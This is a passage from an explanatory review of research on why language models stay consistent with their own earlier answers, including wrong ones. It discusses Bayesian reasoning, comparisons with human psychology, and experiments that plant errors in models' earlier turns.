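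The paper's other main argument is about where first errors come from. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a model fresh from pretraining to invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. This could explain the first wrong date in a conversation, but not what the model does with it afterwards.

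### A note in one's own handwriting

Giving weight to an earlier answer can be reasonable. Suppose a person has forgotten yesterday and finds a note in their own handwriting that reads, "The receipts add up to 412." If the receipts are still on the desk and the person can add them up reliably, the note adds no information. If the receipts are gone, the note is their best evidence, and they should trust it as much as they trust their own arithmetic.

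Let $H$ be the claim that the total is 412, $E$ the receipts and $N$ the note. For someone who can do the sum perfectly,

$$P(H\mid E,N)=P(H\mid E)$$

Without the receipts, only $P(H\mid N)$ is left, which depends on how often the writer gets such sums right.

Real people make slips, so the note can be useful even when the receipts are available. Suppose the question is only which of two totals is right, and the person chooses correctly 75% of the time. If a new count agrees with the note and the slips are independent, the probability that both are right is

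$$\frac{0.75^2}{0.75^2+0.25^2}=0.9$$

But the same person may misread the same receipt twice. A matching note from an equally careful stranger would be stronger confirmation, because the stranger is less likely to repeat the mistake. The handwriting helps in judging how reliable the writer was, but it isn't a reason to trust the note more than an equally reliable stranger's.

In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma still had the information behind its answer, because the question remained in the context and the model had chosen its letter without writing out any reasoning. The software had picked the letter at random according to the model's own probabilities, so including it in the context afterwards added no new evidence, yet the model became more confident.

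A reasoning model may work on a problem for thousands of tokens, after which the software deletes the thinking and leaves only the short answer in the transcript. Trusting that answer is reasonable if the model has to reply quickly in the next turn, but less so if it can think for just as long again. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models treat a visible answer as a substitute for the evidence behind it. That would be sensible when the evidence is gone, but harmful when the model can still see it.

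Ni's results also look partly irrational by this standard. Qwen could work through the question again whether or not its earlier solution was visible, so a correct note should have had roughly the same influence in both cases. Instead, the note's success differed by 40 points. The experiment doesn't show whether Qwen gave too much weight to the replayed solution or, when no solution was there, to the bare note.

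An error injected into a model's earlier answer may show signs that the model didn't write it. Similarly, a person who finds "7 is an even number" in their own handwriting has good reason to doubt that they wrote it, or that they were thinking clearly at the time. A model that rejects an obviously planted mistake may therefore still defend a plausible one of its own.

### Comparisons with human psychology

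Two theories from psychology resemble the consistency explanation. Leon Festinger proposed cognitive dissonance theory in 1957. In it, people feel discomfort when their actions and beliefs conflict, and they may change a belief to relieve it. Daryl Bem's later self-perception theory explains many of the same findings without assuming any discomfort. In it, people partly infer what they believe from what they see themselves do, much as an outside observer would.

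Kumaran and colleagues compare Gemma's behavior with an experiment in which people watched moving dots. The participants first chose between two directions and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned toward the option they had chosen. One proposed explanation is that people commit to a choice and stop considering the alternatives, which saves effort and keeps their judgments consistent.

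Researchers can remove a language model's earlier choice completely, which they can't do with a person who remembers it. Gemma's bias disappeared when researchers hid its answer. This fits self-perception, since the model no longer had any behavior from which to infer a belief. But it doesn't rule out something like dissonance, which also requires some trace of the earlier answer.

If self-perception works like observation, a reader should give a record similar weight whether it is their own or someone else's. Ni's results fit that idea, since the model's own solutions and quoted ones had equal effects. However, the worked reasoning in the solutions could have persuaded the model without it inferring anything about what their author believed.

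The two theories explain human behaviour by motives, but these experiments don't show that the model feels discomfort, wants to appear consistent or is trying to protect its reputation. They weren't designed to rule out such states either. Kumaran and colleagues write of a "drive for self-consistency", but they measured the model's choices and probabilities. A model could make the same choices because it had learned that statements in a document usually agree.

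### Why thinking helps with running sums but not with split requests

Any explanation also has to account for two results for reasoning models that seem to conflict. The Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested with thinking enabled were as accurate after a history of wrong totals as after a history of right ones. But OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, both from 2025, lost more than a third of their performance when a request was split across several turns.

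One likely reason is that the model's earlier replies cause only part of the loss on split requests. When Li and colleagues replaced those replies with "Acknowledged", scores regained about a seventh of the loss. If their result also holds for o3 and R1, thinking could remove the influence of a model's earlier answers and still leave most of the loss.

Li and colleagues found that removing the old replies tended to help more where the loss was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 30 combinations of model and task. This correlation may overstate the role of the old replies, because the researchers calculated both the loss and the recovery by subtracting the same sharded score. If that score is low by chance, both numbers go up, which produces some correlation even when the replies do no harm.

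The tasks also require different kinds of reasoning. In the running-sum task, each message is a complete instruction that the model only has to carry out. In a split request, the model has to collect details from several messages, determine whether it has everything it needs, and detect when a new detail invalidates an old calculation.

The training explanation accounts for this difference fairly well. Reinforcement learning on complete problems rewards careful calculation, which the running sum requires. It doesn't teach the model to wait for information, because nothing is missing from those problems. Context-following can explain why recalculating helps with wrong totals, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model answers before the request is complete.

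The comparison is uncertain because it involves different models, and because planted wrong answers did make Gemini 2.5 Pro perform worse when it had a small thinking budget. A better test would give the same reasoning model both tasks, with thinking on and off.

### Why models drop a planted answer in a new turn but keep it in mid-reply

Gemma changed a planted wrong answer to a trivial question in 74.5% of cases when a new message asked for its final answer. Tsui put errors into replies that 14 models were still writing. On average, the models recovered from 49.9% of the errors on trivial questions and about a fifth of those in math. In both experiments the error was in the context and in the model's own turn, so the difference can't be explained by whether the error was present or whether it appeared to be the model's own.

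Whether the model's turn has ended probably affects whether it revises an answer. A user's message asks for an answer, so the model has to produce one. In Gemma's case, the message also invited the model to change its answer, and some versions included advice from another model. In Tsui's test, the model could end a reply that already looked finished. Models learn from example conversations to stop after a complete answer and to write a new one after a new question. That would produce both results without any tendency to stay consistent with the mistake. The success of "Wait" fits this account, because the word makes the reply look unfinished without changing how the error is labelled, although it also hints at a mistake.

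A correction is also more awkward to write within a reply than in a new turn. Gemma could give the other letter in a new turn without mentioning the first. Mid-reply, a model has to contradict the sentence it has just written, and such contradictions are rare in polished training examples. The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this distinction matters, since their models often reached the right answer without saying that the earlier step was wrong.

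Ni's study gives another reason to suspect position. Moving a note between the system message and the user's message, but always before the question, changed the error rate by only a few points. Moving it within the user's message, from before the question to after the answer options, raised the error rate by 7.8 points for a bare note and lowered it by 27.3 points for a note with a false argument. Researchers who change both the role and the position of a sentence could therefore mistake an effect of position for an effect of role.

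However, a new turn doesn't reliably remove the influence of a wrong answer. When Nam and colleagues repeated the question in a new message, accuracy still fell substantially on harder problems. The contrast between Gemma and the models Tsui tested may also be partly due to the choice of models, since Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the trivial errors in the middle of its own reply.

A simple experiment could separate these possibilities. After the planted error, the software would close the model's turn, and the user would write only "Continue." If the model then corrected the error as often as it does after a new question, the end of the turn would be enough to explain the difference. If it still didn't correct the error, the request for an answer would matter more. Repeating the test with the same error in a user's message would show how much it matters whose message contains the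 error when the model starts a new reply in both cases.
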